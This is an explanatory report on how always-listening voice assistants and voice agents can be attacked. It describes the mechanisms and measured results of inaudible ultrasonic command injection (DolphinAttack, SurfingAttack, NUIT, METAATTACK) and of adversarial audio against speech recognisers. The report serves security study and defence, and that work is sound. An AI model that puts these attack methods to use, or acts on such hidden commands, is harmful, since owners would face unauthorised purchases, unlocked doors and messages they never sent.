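# Attacks through the voice channel on always-listening AI agents that can act

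## How an assistant turns sound into action

A voice assistant is software that answers or carries out spoken requests. Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, for example, run on phones, watches and smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo. Half of US households with an internet connection own a smart speaker or smart display, according to the Parks Associates research in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026).

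Most of these products are always-listening assistants. Their software continuously analyses the microphone signal for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and processes the speech that follows as a request. Some are also voice agents, meaning they carry out actions, such as placing an order or unlocking a door, through software tools or connected devices.

Voice assistants are vulnerable because their microphones pick up any sound that reaches them, and most have only weak ways to tell who gave a command. Researchers have sent commands using sound too high-pitched for people to hear, and using audio altered so that software recognizes words a listener would miss. Attackers can also use third-party voice apps with easily confused names. Devices sometimes wake by mistake as well.

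### One request, step by step

When someone says "Alexa, reorder coffee" to an Amazon Echo, a small software detector on the device processes the sound first. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the Echo compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, and by default it sends no audio to Amazon's servers until it finds a match or somebody presses the button.

Apple published a fuller account of its "Hey Siri" detector in 2017, and the first stage of its later systems keeps the same basic scheme. The microphone produces 16,000 samples a second, which the software converts into snapshots of the sound spectrum, each covering about a hundredth of a second. A neural network takes about twenty snapshots at a time and outputs a probability for each of roughly twenty classes of speech sound, most of them fragments of "Hey Siri". The detector then adds up the evidence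 that the fragments arrived in the right order:

F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here i is a position in the phrase and t is a moment in time. q is the network's log score for the sound that belongs at position i, s is a penalty for staying at that position, and m is a penalty for moving on to the next. The "max" keeps the better fit of two histories, one in which the speaker is still on the same sound and one in which the speaker has just left the previous sound. The formula has no term for who is speaking. The value of F at the last position is the score for the whole phrase, and Siri wakes if it exceeds a threshold.

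A detector that runs all day on a battery has to be small, and small models make more mistakes, so makers use larger models to check its matches. In early versions of Apple's design, a network with 32 units per layer ran on a low-power chip and, on a match, woke the main processor, which checked the sound again using a network with 192 units per layer. Amazon does its second check in the cloud. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon Alexa’s new wake word research at Interspeech*, the device sends a larger model a short snippet that includes the half-second before the wake word seems to start. On snippets where the device had misjudged the start of the wake word, one of these larger models made 60% fewer false acceptances than an older standard design.

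If the cloud model finds no wake word, the service discards the utterance and instructs the device to close the audio stream. Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, a guide for companies that build Alexa into their products, lists "Alex" and "election" among the words that can cause a false activation (a device waking when nobody said the wake word). The cloud check also looks for the real wake word coming from media, such as an Amazon commercial. This is one of the few steps in the chain at which the software checks a sound's source as well as its content.

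Once the audio has passed, a speech recogniser turns it into text. Language-understanding software then matches the text to an intent (reorder a product) and fills in the details (coffee), and Amazon's shop places the order with the customer's default payment and shipping settings. Other requests go to a skill, which is a third-party voice application that a user opens by speaking its name. If the user leaves out the name, Amazon may send the request's content to several skills and launch the one it selects as best suited.

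Some requests no longer need a wake word. Amazon's Follow Up Mode lets a user continue a conversation without repeating it, and Amazon turns the mode on for compatible Echo devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant built for more complex requests. Without a fixed phrase to detect, the device has much weaker evidence of whether speech is meant for it. Amazon acknowledges that the software sometimes mistakes conversation between two people for a follow-up request.

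### Models that take the sound directly

Engineers call the chain above a cascade, a series of separate components that each pass their output to the next. An audio-language model is a language model that shortens this chain by taking sound as input, without a separate transcription step. It can also issue tool calls, which are structured requests that make outside software do something, such as send an email.

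*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in such systems, distinguishes designs by what the language model receives. In a cascade, the model receives text. In some newer designs it receives continuous numerical representations of the sound, and in others it receives the sound as discrete tokens, which it processes much as it processes words.

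*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. A cascade adds delay, passes early errors to later stages and discards tone of voice and overlapping speech, but its intermediate outputs make errors easier to locate. A model that works on sound keeps more of this information, but its decisions are harder to see, particularly when the same model also plans and calls tools.

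With a classic assistant, a defender can inspect the transcript and limit the assistant to a list of intents. An audio-language model may produce no transcript, and its possible actions depend on which tools the developer has connected. The extra acoustic detail might help the model tell a television from a person in the room, but it might equally give an attacker more to manipulate. Only testing can settle which effect is larger. Not all commercial products have switched to audio-language models. Amazon still creates a text transcript of each spoken Alexa request as part of working out what to do.

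Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation of speech becomes stored memory, a plan or a request ready for execution. Before that point, the system can drop a wrong interpretation without consequences. Newer systems interpret speech while the user is still talking, so they may already be preparing an action when the user says "no, wait". The boundary is also the last point at which the system can check the speaker's authority and reject the order without having to undo anything.

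### Setting the threshold

Wake-word detectors make two kinds of error. They can wake without the wake word, which is a false acceptance, or miss a real wake word, which is a false rejection. Apple measures false acceptances per hour of listening and false rejections as a share of genuine attempts. Raising the detection threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Apple softens this trade-off with a second, lower threshold. When a sound passes the lower threshold but not the main one, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds in case the user repeats the phrase.

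Researchers usually fix one error rate and compare detectors on the other. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) compares detectors at 0.1 false alarms an hour, and *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) minimises false rejections subject to a cap of 0.5 false alarms an hour. Over a 168-hour week, those rates come to about 17 and 84 false wakes. The second test ran recorded utterances together without silence, so a device at that setting would wake less often in a home, where speech is less constant. Apple used thousands of hours of recordings because it wanted to measure rates as low as one false wake a week, and a single week of audio would contain only about one such event.

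Later stages involve the same trade-off. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes a check developed at Samsung that runs after the speech recogniser and blocks a request if a model is confident enough that it was unintentional. The data included 3,667 interactions from a commercial assistant, of which human annotators had marked 1,309 as unintentional. At a confidence threshold of 0.85, the basic model blocked 55% of unintentional requests, but also 21% of genuine requests made in noise or other difficult conditions. Raising the threshold to 0.90 reduced the share of unintentional requests blocked to 25% and the share of genuine ones to 11%.

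The team then added a layer that learns from users' reactions, such as saying "stop" or repeating a command. At 0.90, this version stopped 41% of the unintentional requests and blocked under 7% of the genuine ones, so a better model can improve both numbers at once. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the test data included interactions the layer had learned from.

This tuning offers limited protection against an attacker, because the threshold separates sounds that resemble the wake word from sounds that do not. A clear recording of the wake word will score as well as the owner's voice.

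### An open channel

A typed request comes with some evidence of its origin, because somebody unlocked a phone or signed in to an account. A spoken request lacks that evidence, and the microphone can pick it up from any direction along with other sounds in the room. Wang and colleagues make the general point that recognising speech correctly does not establish where it came from, whether the speaker was addressing the device, or whether the speaker had authority to give the instruction. A cascade can therefore transcribe every word correctly and still act on an instruction from the wrong person.

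Assistants respond to any nearby voice partly because their makers chose this. Apple built the original "Hey Siri" detector to respond to anyone nearby, then added an enrolment step in which the owner records a few phrases, so that the phone would mostly wake for that voice. Apple wanted to keep the phone from waking when the owner says "seriously", or when another person says "Hey Siri" or "cereal". Comparing voices makes sense on a personal phone but works against the purpose of a kitchen speaker. At the launch of Alexa+ in Japan in October 2026, Amazon's regional manager Gianmaria Visconti argued that everyone in a household, including children and elderly relatives, should be able to use AI just by speaking, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). A device that responds to everyone in the house will also tend to respond to anyone else within earshot.

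### What speech can set off in late 2026

People can do quite a lot by voice, at least with Alexa. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* lists "Check out my cart" and "Place my order" among the phrases customers can say. Travel booking by voice is newer. Travolution's *Amazon expands Alexa+ with four partners, including Expedia* describes hotel bookings through Expedia, planned to start in 2026. Wilmot (2026), in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, reported in October that flights, hotels, trains and car hire through the travel company eDreams ODIGEO would reach Echo speakers within weeks. At the Japanese launch, an Amazon manager asked Alexa+ aloud to add a rain jacket to the cart, and it did. The manager then asked for a restaurant table for four, and the assistant began checking availability.

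The Echo Dot that Amazon (2026) announced in October costs $99.99 and is the first Dot with a built-in hub that connects directly to lights, locks and thermostats.

Alexa for Shopping, the assistant for Amazon's store, is harder to classify because sources differ on where it runs. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported in May that it was launching on Echo devices as well as on the app and website, but Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* lists only the app and the website. Sood (2026), in *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*, likewise places its October expansion to over 100 tasks in the app and on the desktop site. Amazon says the assistant accepts voice, touch or both (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). In the app and on the site, however, customers have to open it first, which makes it a much poorer target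 for a voice from across the room.

| Action | Can speech to an Echo start it? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or reordering from Amazon | Yes | On by default; the owner can require a spoken code or switch it off (Amazon) |
| Booking travel | Yes, once the partner's service is live | Expedia (Travolution); eDreams ODIGEO (Wilmot) |
| Operating lights, locks, thermostats and cameras | Yes | The device must be compatible and connected to Alexa (Amazon) |
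| Calling phone numbers | Yes | Up to 100 numbers in four countries; no emergency numbers by default (Amazon) |
| Texting from the owner's phone | Yes | Needs Alexa+ and a phone connected by Bluetooth; the text goes out from the owner's own number (Amazon) |
| Sending email | Yes | Needs Alexa+ and a linked email account (Amazon) |
| Managing subscriptions and delivery instructions through Alexa for Shopping | Announced for the app and website only | The customer opens the assistant first, then types or speaks (Sood) |

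Siri can also act on a phone by voice. During set-up, Apple has owners record phrases that include "Hey Siri, send a message". Assistants will probably be able to take more kinds of action in future. Tate (2026), in *Amazon is reportedly working on a more powerful agentic Alexa assistant*, describes a project codenamed Moonraker that would make Alexa better at multi-step tasks.

### Where unwanted commands come from

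The most obvious source of commands is someone nearby, such as a child ordering toys, a guest, or a stranger speaking through an open window. A nearby attacker can also hide the command, using either ultrasonic command injection or adversarial audio. Ultrasonic command injection uses sound too high for people to hear, which the microphone itself turns back into an audible-range signal. Adversarial audio is sound altered so that a machine extracts a command where a person notices something else or nothing odd.

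Media played in the room can also activate an assistant. Amazon gives the example of someone saying "Alexa" on the radio or television. Saraswat and colleagues describe a worse case, in which television dialogue resembling the wake word produces a clean, valid transcript, the assistant responds, and the same thing happens the next day. Most of these activations are accidental, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately, and a broadcast or popular video reaches many homes at once.

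In skill squatting, a third-party developer publishes a skill whose name is likely to be confused with another's, so the assistant may open the wrong one when the user speaks. The developer doesn't need to make any sound. This puts users' money at risk because some skills take payment details directly from the customer, and Amazon warns that its voice-purchasing settings may not apply to those sales.

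A device can also be triggered by accident, when it wakes on a word similar to its wake word or treats a remark to a friend as a follow-up request. How often this happens in real homes has to be measured, because laboratory caps on false alarms are a poor guide.

These sources affect different stages of the chain. A stricter wake-word threshold helps against accidental activations and some television dialogue, but not against a misleading skill name, which takes effect only after the speech has been recognised. Voice matching might stop a stranger, but it will not help when the owner says "seriously" and wakes the phone by mistake.

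### Evidence and measures

Researchers have studied these problems with several methods, which answer different questions. In laboratory experiments, they play crafted sounds at a microphone or feed audio files to a speech recogniser. These experiments can show that an attack works under stated conditions, but not how often criminals use it. Surveys of skill stores count easily confused names, which measures opportunity more than harm. Recordings and incident reports from homes document real events, usually with little control over the circumstances. Demonstrations on commercial devices carry an attack through to a purchase or an open door, often on a handful of products.

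Sandbox tests give a voice agent simulated tools and run many scripted attempts, which helps estimate success rates, but the agent's actions have no real effect. Xu and colleagues rightly distinguish evidence from a simulated call from evidence of a verified change in an outside service. Tests of defences are the last kind, and what they show depends heavily on whether they include an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it.

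Two measures recur throughout this report. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wants. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence wrongly flags or blocks.

Suppose researchers play a hidden "unlock the door" command 200 times. The device wakes 120 times, transcribes the command correctly 80 times and unlocks the door 30 times. The attack success rate is 60%, 40% or 15%, depending on whether success means waking the device, getting the command transcribed correctly or unlocking the door. Two papers can therefore report very different figures for equally strong attacks. Repeating the command also raises the chance of success. If each try has an independent 15% chance of unlocking the door, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%.

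Now suppose the researchers add a detector, and the door opens in only 4 of 200 attacks, a rate of 2%. A detector that blocked every request would bring that rate down to 0%, so they also test 1,000 ordinary requests. The detector blocks 20 of them, a false positive rate of 2%. At that rate, a household that makes 30 requests a day would have about 219 genuine ones blocked each year. If it faced one real attack in that time, nearly every alarm would be false, and the owner would have a strong reason to switch the detector off.

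## Laboratory experiments with ultrasonic commands

People hear sounds up to about 20 kilohertz (20,000 vibrations a second), and most adults hear little near that limit. Makers of phones and smart speakers design their microphones for the same range and add a filter behind the microphone to remove higher frequencies. In theory, a command sent as ultrasound should never reach the speech recogniser.

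A voice agent can pick up an ultrasonic command because microphones and their amplifiers distort loud, high-pitched sound. The distortion creates a copy of the command in the audible range before the signal reaches the filter that removes ultrasound.

### How the microphone recovers the speech

An ideal microphone is linear, meaning that its output has the same shape as the sound coming in and contains no new frequencies. Real ones fall slightly short. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, one of the first demonstrations of ultrasonic command injection, modelled a microphone with two terms:

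s_out(t) = A·s_in(t) + B·s_in(t)²

Here s_in is the sound arriving at time t, and s_out is the electrical signal the microphone produces. The first term, with gain A, reproduces the sound at its original pitch, so if the sound is ultrasonic, the filter removes this term. The second term, with gain B, is the distortion. B is small, and nobody notices the distortion with ordinary sounds.

To exploit the second term, an attacker varies the strength of a high tone to follow the waveform of a recorded command, much as an AM radio station does with a radio wave. The tone swings above and below zero so quickly that it averages to zero over any short stretch. Squaring makes the negative swings positive, so the average now rises and falls with the strength of the tone, which follows the speech. The filter, which is meant to keep ultrasound out, then smooths away the fast swings and lets the slow average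 through, completing the conversion back into speech.

Squaring also adds a weaker signal to the copy, made of the speech multiplied by itself, and some proposed detectors look for this residue. Zhang and colleagues measured the copy's distortion on a standard scale, using the word "Hey". The word scored 3.1 when played aloud and recorded on a phone, and 7.6 when sent as ultrasound. Speech recognisers can usually cope with scores below 8, so the ultrasonic copy was only just usable.

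Researchers disagree about which component causes the distortion. Zhang and colleagues measured the microphone's output before it reached the amplifier and found the distortion already there. *MetaGuardian* (2025) attributes it to the amplifier. The answer makes no difference to the device's owner, since both components come before the filter.

The strength of the recovered speech depends on the square of the ultrasound's strength, which also limits an attacker's range. If the ultrasound arriving at the microphone is half as strong, the recovered speech is only a quarter as strong. A hidden command therefore weakens faster with distance than an ordinary voice, even before accounting for air absorbing ultrasound faster than speech.

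### DolphinAttack: many devices, short distances

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on sixteen models: six iPhones, an Apple Watch, an iPad, a MacBook, a Windows laptop, two Nexus devices, a Samsung phone, a Huawei phone, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. Together, they ran seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. In one test, a researcher woke the assistant by hand and the ultrasound carried only the command. In the other, the ultrasound also had to wake the device with the wake word.

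Fifteen of the sixteen models accepted a hidden command, and every model that could be woken by voice woke to a hidden wake word. But only the iPhone 4s (175 centimetres), the Echo (165 centimetres) and the Apple Watch accepted a command from more than a metre away. Eight models needed the source within 31 centimetres. The iPhone 6 Plus accepted no commands and woke only when the source was 2 centimetres away.

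The researchers used sequences of hidden commands to start a FaceTime call on an iPhone, which would let an attacker listen to the room. They also switched a phone to airplane mode, played music on the Echo and manipulated the Audi's navigation system. The Echo's test command was "Open the back door". In the distance tests, an attempt succeeded if the transcript matched the command word for word, so success on the Echo meant that Alexa had recognized the request, not that a door had opened.

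The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers worked in a quiet laboratory, with the device's microphone pointing straight at the source. They tuned the signal to each model and, where a device had several microphones, attacked the one that responded best. Two iPhone SEs with identical specifications gave similar results, at 30 and 21 centimetres, so an attacker could plausibly practise on one phone and then attack another of the same model. Different iPhones running the same assistant gave very different results, which suggests that hardware was the main cause of the variation.

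Background noise interfered most with longer commands. With an Apple Watch as the target, the hidden "Hey Siri" worked every time against simulated office and café noise, and 90% of the time against simulated street noise. The success rate for "Turn on airplane mode" fell from 100% with office noise to 80% with café noise and 30% with street noise. A command fails if the recogniser misses one essential word, so longer commands are more likely to fail.

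Siri also checked whether "Hey Siri" came from its owner, while the Echo accepted the wake word from anyone. To test this check, Zhang and colleagues enrolled one synthetic voice on an iPhone 4s and tried 89 others. Thirty-five of them (39%) woke the phone. Siri did not check the speaker's voice on the command that followed, and it recognised the command in all 89 voices. The phone and the synthetic voices were old, so the 39% is weak evidence about current ones. In 2023, researchers who had developed a later attack still knew of no assistant that checked the speaker's voice on the command itself.

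### Attacking from further away

Song and Mittal (2017) reported similar results in *Inaudible Voice Commands*. Their attack had a 100% success rate on an Android phone from 3 metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo from 2 metres. According to Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), whose paper is also called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, the extra range made the attack partly audible.

Roy and colleagues explained why the early inaudible attacks worked only at short range. Loudspeakers, like microphones, distort loud ultrasound. When an attacker turns up the power to reach a distant device, the loudspeaker itself starts to produce an audible copy of the command, which people nearby hear. The early attacks used low power to stay inaudible, and this limited their range.

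They addressed this by dividing the command among an array of loudspeakers, so that each leaked only a faint, low-pitched remnant. They chose the division that kept the total leakage furthest below the threshold of human hearing. In their measurements, the leakage stayed 5 to 10 decibels below that threshold.

The researchers sent 984 commands to an Amazon Echo and 200 to smartphones, with 130 different background noises. The Echo woke to half of the hidden wake words at 24 feet (about 7 metres). The range was 27 feet for Siri on an iPhone and 30 feet (about 9 metres) for a Samsung phone. It was slightly shorter when every word of a full command had to get through. The two phones checked for the owner's voice, so the researchers assumed that the attacker already had a synthetic copy of it.

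Roy and colleagues investigated whether someone in a parked car could control the speakers in nearby houses. Their equipment worked from outside a house only when the windows were open. With doors and windows closed, the walls and glass weakened the ultrasound too much. The researchers suspected that more power might overcome this but did not test it.

### Through the table

Sound also travels through solids, often with less loss than through air. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) hid a small transmitter under a table and sent commands through the tabletop to phones lying on it. To check that the commands were travelling through the table, they blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. This stopped the attack through the air but not the one through the table.

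The researchers tested seventeen phones and succeeded with fifteen, eleven running Google Assistant and four running Siri. The attack failed on a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, both of which have curved backs. To test whether software explained the difference, the researchers installed the same operating system on the Note 10+ and on a Xiaomi phone that had been vulnerable. The attack still worked only on the Xiaomi, so the shape and materials of the phone's body are the most likely explanation.

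The table's material mattered at least as much as the phone. Metal and glass carried the commands well. Medium-density fibreboard, a common furniture material, carried them no further than about 50 centimetres, and a plastic tabletop blocked them. The longest range, 30 feet with 100% success, was on a six-inch-wide strip of aluminium, the longest piece the team could buy. Few people keep their phones on a surface like that.

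Noise in the room interfered less because the energy travels inside the table. With the transmitter 30 centimetres from a Google Pixel, the hidden wake word worked in all 20 attempts at every noise level, and a request to read a message still worked 80% of the time with restaurant or airport noise. The commands also worked every time on the Pixel, wherever the researchers placed it and whichever way they turned it, and at least 90% of the time on a Xiaomi phone.

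Dictation was less reliable. When the researchers tried to dictate a text message while people talked loudly nearby, the assistant missed the whole message about half the time. Even when people close to the phone talked only moderately loudly, the assistant nearly always added their words to the message.

Yan and colleagues also added a way to hear the phone's answers. The attack first turned down the phone's volume, and a hidden microphone under the table picked up the quiet replies. They got a phone to read out a one-time passcode from a text message, the kind many services use to confirm a person's identity, and held a conversation through a call that appeared to come from the phone's owner. Unlike earlier attacks, which could only give commands, this one could also steal information.

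The attacker, however, needs access to the room beforehand, a suitable table, a phone left lying on it and, if the assistant checks voices, a copy of the owner's voice. Five volunteers didn't notice the attack when they weren't looking at their screens, but the test was small, and a lit screen could still reveal the attack. *SUAD* (2025) returned to attacks through solid surfaces, presenting a new one along with a signal meant to block it.

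### Using the victim's own loudspeakers

All of these attacks need special equipment near the target. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) describes an attack, NUIT, that removes this requirement. It uses sound near the top of the human hearing range, which most adults barely hear but many ordinary loudspeakers can play. An app, a website or a video can therefore carry the command, and the attacker can be anywhere.

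The attack has two versions. In the first, a device's loudspeaker plays the command to the microphone on the same device. Assistants mute or lower their own loudspeakers soon after detecting the wake word, so the whole command has to arrive before then. One test command worked in English, Chinese and French but failed in Spanish because it took too long to say. In the second version, one device attacks another, such as a television attacking a smart speaker, and this time limit doesn't apply.

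Xia and colleagues tested seventeen devices. The first version of the attack worked on ten, but it could also silence the assistant's reply on only three of them, all iPhones. On the other seven, the owner might hear the assistant respond. The second version worked on sixteen of the seventeen. In one demonstration, a computer opened a web page containing the hidden sound, which made a nearby Android phone unlock a smart lock.

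The range of an attack depended heavily on the pair of devices. Xia and colleagues measured range as the furthest distance at which at least 80% of attempts succeeded. A Samsung television could attack an Echo Dot from 3.5 metres and an LG phone from 4.6 metres, but an iPhone XR from only 35 centimetres. Phones were poor attackers. An iPhone XR could reach most other devices from only a few centimetres, and the LG phone's loudspeaker was too weak at high pitches to attack any device. Xia and colleagues think the Echo and Google Home were easier to reach partly because they didn't check whose voice had said the wake word, a check that rejects badly distorted copies of a voice as well as strangers.

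The command worked more reliably in quieter surroundings. In 100 attempts between two phones 25 centimetres apart, it worked every time with bedroom noise, 90% of the time with office noise and 40% of the time with café noise. The victim's loudspeaker also had to be turned up well above halfway, and loud sound in the same recording could drown out the command. Some compressed audio formats removed the highest frequencies, which stopped the attack on Siri. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some young people can hear the sound.

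NUIT is the most worrying of these attacks in principle, because one recording could reach many homes without anybody planting a device. The experiments don't show that such a campaign would work. Xia and colleagues attacked only their own devices, from a web page that no other computer could open. A real attacker wouldn't know the victims' loudspeakers, volumes or distances, and the results suggest that many combinations would fail.

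### Why the iPhone 6 Plus resisted

The iPhone 6 Plus was the only phone that resisted NUIT, and it had also resisted DolphinAttack. Xia and colleagues compared its microphone with an iPhone X's by playing high tones at increasing volume. The iPhone X began to distort at a moderate level, while the 6 Plus stayed linear until the sound was extremely loud, apparently because its amplifier boosted incoming sound less. With so little distortion, the squared term added almost nothing to the recorded signal.

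The iPhone 6 Plus was also bad at hearing quiet speech. When Xia and colleagues played an audible command at the level of a soft voice from 30 centimetres away, the 6 Plus woke 45% of the time and never understood the command, while the iPhone X and XR did both every time. The researchers guess that Apple moved to more sensitive microphones for this reason. A maker who wants an assistant to hear quiet speech from across a room cannot block ultrasonic commands just by making the microphone less sensitive.

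### A long-range attack in a travel bag

Earlier long-range attacks required bulky equipment. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of DolphinAttack that reached an iPhone X from 19.8 metres and an iPhone SE from 10 metres, but needed a large loudspeaker array and external power. The paper's own system, METAATTACK, fits in a travel bag. It sends the sound through an acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose internal shape controls how sound waves pass through it. The metamaterial concentrates the ultrasound and blocks audible leakage.

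The tests covered twelve devices running Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Xiaomi's XiaoAI and Huawei's Xiaoyi. On average, 76% of attempts to send a false message succeeded at 8.85 metres. The iPhone 14 Pro was the most vulnerable, with 90% success at 9.2 metres. Without the metamaterial, the same loudspeakers had an average range of 2.72 metres.

METAATTACK also tested everyday conditions more extensively than the earlier studies. Here Ning and colleagues defined range as the distance at which at least half of the attempts worked. Noise of 70 to 75 decibels, about the level of city traffic, shortened the range by roughly a metre. Between two tall buildings in a light wind, the range stayed at 8.6 metres. It fell to 6.2 metres when volunteers walked slowly with a phone in their hand, and to 4.1 metres when they walked briskly with the phone in a pocket.

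Walls, windows and curtains remained serious obstacles, so the attack between buildings presumably needed a clear path through the air. Like Roy and colleagues seven years earlier, Ning and colleagues assumed that the attacker could imitate the owner's voice. Some modern systems need only a few voice samples to do this, so the assumption is more plausible than it was in 2018.

Forty-two volunteers aged 8 to 30 listened for audible leakage in a very quiet room, and only a few heard anything, all from within half a metre. This is better evidence of stealth than the five-person tests in earlier work, but it isn't conclusive. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the air itself can turn strong ultrasound into audible sound, and that someone with an ear inside the narrow beam might notice it.

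In another test, the researchers sent each command in a sequence several times. Each step succeeded in 49 of 50 rounds, and the whole sequence in 47. If the tries had been independent, each with the 76% success rate measured at long range, fewer than one step in a thousand should have failed, rather than one in 50. When one try failed, the next was probably more likely to fail too, for example because the beam was still missing the phone. Calculations that treat repeated tries as independent will therefore tend to overestimate the attacker's chance of success.

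These attacks mostly delivered short commands to conventional assistants, and length was a weakness. In 2026, researchers reported that attackers can also deliver longer spoken prompts inaudibly to language models. This matters for voice agents because they can act on detailed instructions.

### Comparing the results

| Study | Targets | Distance and success rate | What counted as success | Main conditions |
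|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (DolphinAttack) | 16 models | Up to 1.75 m; 15 of 16 models accepted a command | Correct transcript of every word | Quiet room; signal tuned to each model |
| Roy and colleagues | Echo and two phones | 50% at about 7 to 9 m | Device woke | Large array; no closed door or window in the way |
| Yan and colleagues (SurfingAttack) | 17 phones | 100% at about 9 m along metal; about 0.5 m or less on fibreboard | Assistant recognised the command | Hidden transmitter; phone lying on a suitable table |
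| Xia and colleagues (NUIT) | 17 devices | At least 80%, from a few centimetres to 4.6 m | Device accepted the hidden command | Suitable loudspeaker at high volume; little noise |
| Ning and colleagues (METAATTACK) | 12 devices | 76% on average at 8.85 m | Successful attempt to send a false message | Clear path; good aim; copy of the owner's voice |

The teams counted different things as success and attacked different hardware, so these figures can't be used to rank the attacks. The distances also depend on how much equipment the researchers were willing to carry, and Roy and colleagues said that their amplifier limited their range.

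The basic effect, though, is beyond reasonable doubt, because several teams reproduced it over eight years, with different equipment, on products from most of the large manufacturers. It also follows from a well-understood property of electronic components, so a better speech recogniser won't remove it, and one that understands distorted speech better might even make the attack easier. METAATTACK shows that the iPhone 14 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot still had the weakness, but both date from 2022, so the result may not hold for the phones and speakers on sale in late 2026.

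The success rates are much less general. Researchers usually chose a favourable position and often tuned the signal to the model they were testing. The published rates are probably too high for an attacker who doesn't know which phone is in the room or cannot aim at it. The published distances are not upper limits, because a patient attacker with better equipment might succeed from farther away.

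These experiments don't measure how often such attacks happen outside the laboratory, because the researchers made every attempt themselves. The victim of an inaudible command might have nothing to report except a message they don't remember sending, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the attacks aren't happening.

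## Experiments with adversarial audio against speech recognisers

Unlike ultrasonic command injection, which exploits a flaw in the microphone, adversarial audio exploits the speech recogniser. People may hear the altered sound as noise, music or someone saying something else. Ordinary loudspeakers can play it, so a microphone that blocks ultrasound doesn't protect against it.

### How human and machine recognition differ

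Like a wake-word detector, a typical recogniser works from short summaries of the main frequencies in a sound and discards the rest. A decoder then turns a neural network's estimates into a likely sequence of words. People also rely on other things, such as context and memory, and they struggle with speech that is choppy or full of gaps. A change that greatly affects the recogniser can therefore make almost no difference to a listener, and vice versa.

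In the most common form of the attack, the attacker tries to find the smallest change δ to a recording x that makes the recogniser transcribe x + δ as a chosen text.

Some attacks only need to produce a wrong transcript, but an attacker who wants to give an assistant orders has to control the text. Some target transcripts are easier to produce than others. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on automatic speech recognition (ASR), gives the example of a recording of the word "lock", which an attacker could probably get transcribed as "clock" more easily than as "open".

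The results depend most on what the attacker knows about the target model and how the sound reaches the recogniser. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only observe how it behaves. The sound can be supplied directly as a file or sent over the air, where a loudspeaker plays it and a microphone picks it up. An attack on a home smart speaker is normally black-box and over the air, which is the hardest combination.

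### Commands that sound like noise

In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues asked whether attackers could exploit differences between how people and machines recognise speech. They distorted spoken commands to remove features that people use but recognisers ignore. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues repeated this black-box attack over the air against a newer version of Google's recogniser.

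Researchers played distorted and undistorted versions of three commands to two phones from about three metres away in a conference room, with background noise recorded in places such as a casino and a shopping mall. The phones recognised 60% of the distorted commands and 85% of the undistorted ones. Online workers, who earned extra for correct answers, understood 41% of the distorted commands and 81% of the undistorted ones.

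Results varied widely between commands. The phones accepted the distorted "OK Google" 95% of the time, but only 22% of the workers' transcripts had the right meaning. For the distorted "Call 911", 94% of the transcripts were right, but the phones understood the command only 40% of the time. The researchers had thought this version was unintelligible, but they were poor judges because they already knew what it was supposed to say.

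People could hear the hidden commands but had trouble understanding them. The commands measured about 88 decibels at the phones, so anyone in the room would have heard a loud burst of noise. The phones stopped recognising them beyond 3.5 metres.

Carlini and colleagues also ran a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. This time, only one of 377 listener transcripts captured the meaning of the command. In a separate test, just 24% of listeners tried to transcribe the sound, which suggests that most of them didn't take it for speech. Sphinx recognised the first versions only when it received them directly as audio files. To make the attack work through the air, the team had to tailor the sound to one loudspeaker, which took 32 hours for a single command. Sphinx then recognised that command in 82 of 100 plays, from half a metre away in a room with almost no background noise.

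Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, made such attacks less dependent on a particular model and loudspeaker. Their noise-like commands exploit the stage that summarises the sound's frequencies, which is similar in many recognisers. The attack worked on twelve systems, but only from about a foot away.

### Changing what a recording says

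Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, slightly altered ordinary recordings to make DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser, produce false transcripts. The attack was white-box, and they fed the altered recordings in as files. They chose ten false transcripts for each of 100 recorded sentences, and every attempt produced the target transcript exactly.

On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, with a peak about 3% as high. That is roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. Some changes were only 15 decibels quieter, with a peak about 18% as high. The same method could make DeepSpeech transcribe a sentence from classical music. It could also make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing while somebody was speaking, which required the smallest changes.

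Carlini and Wagner called the changes nearly inaudible and encouraged readers to listen for themselves, but they reported no listener study. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily identify the changes made by the attacks that existed when they began their work.

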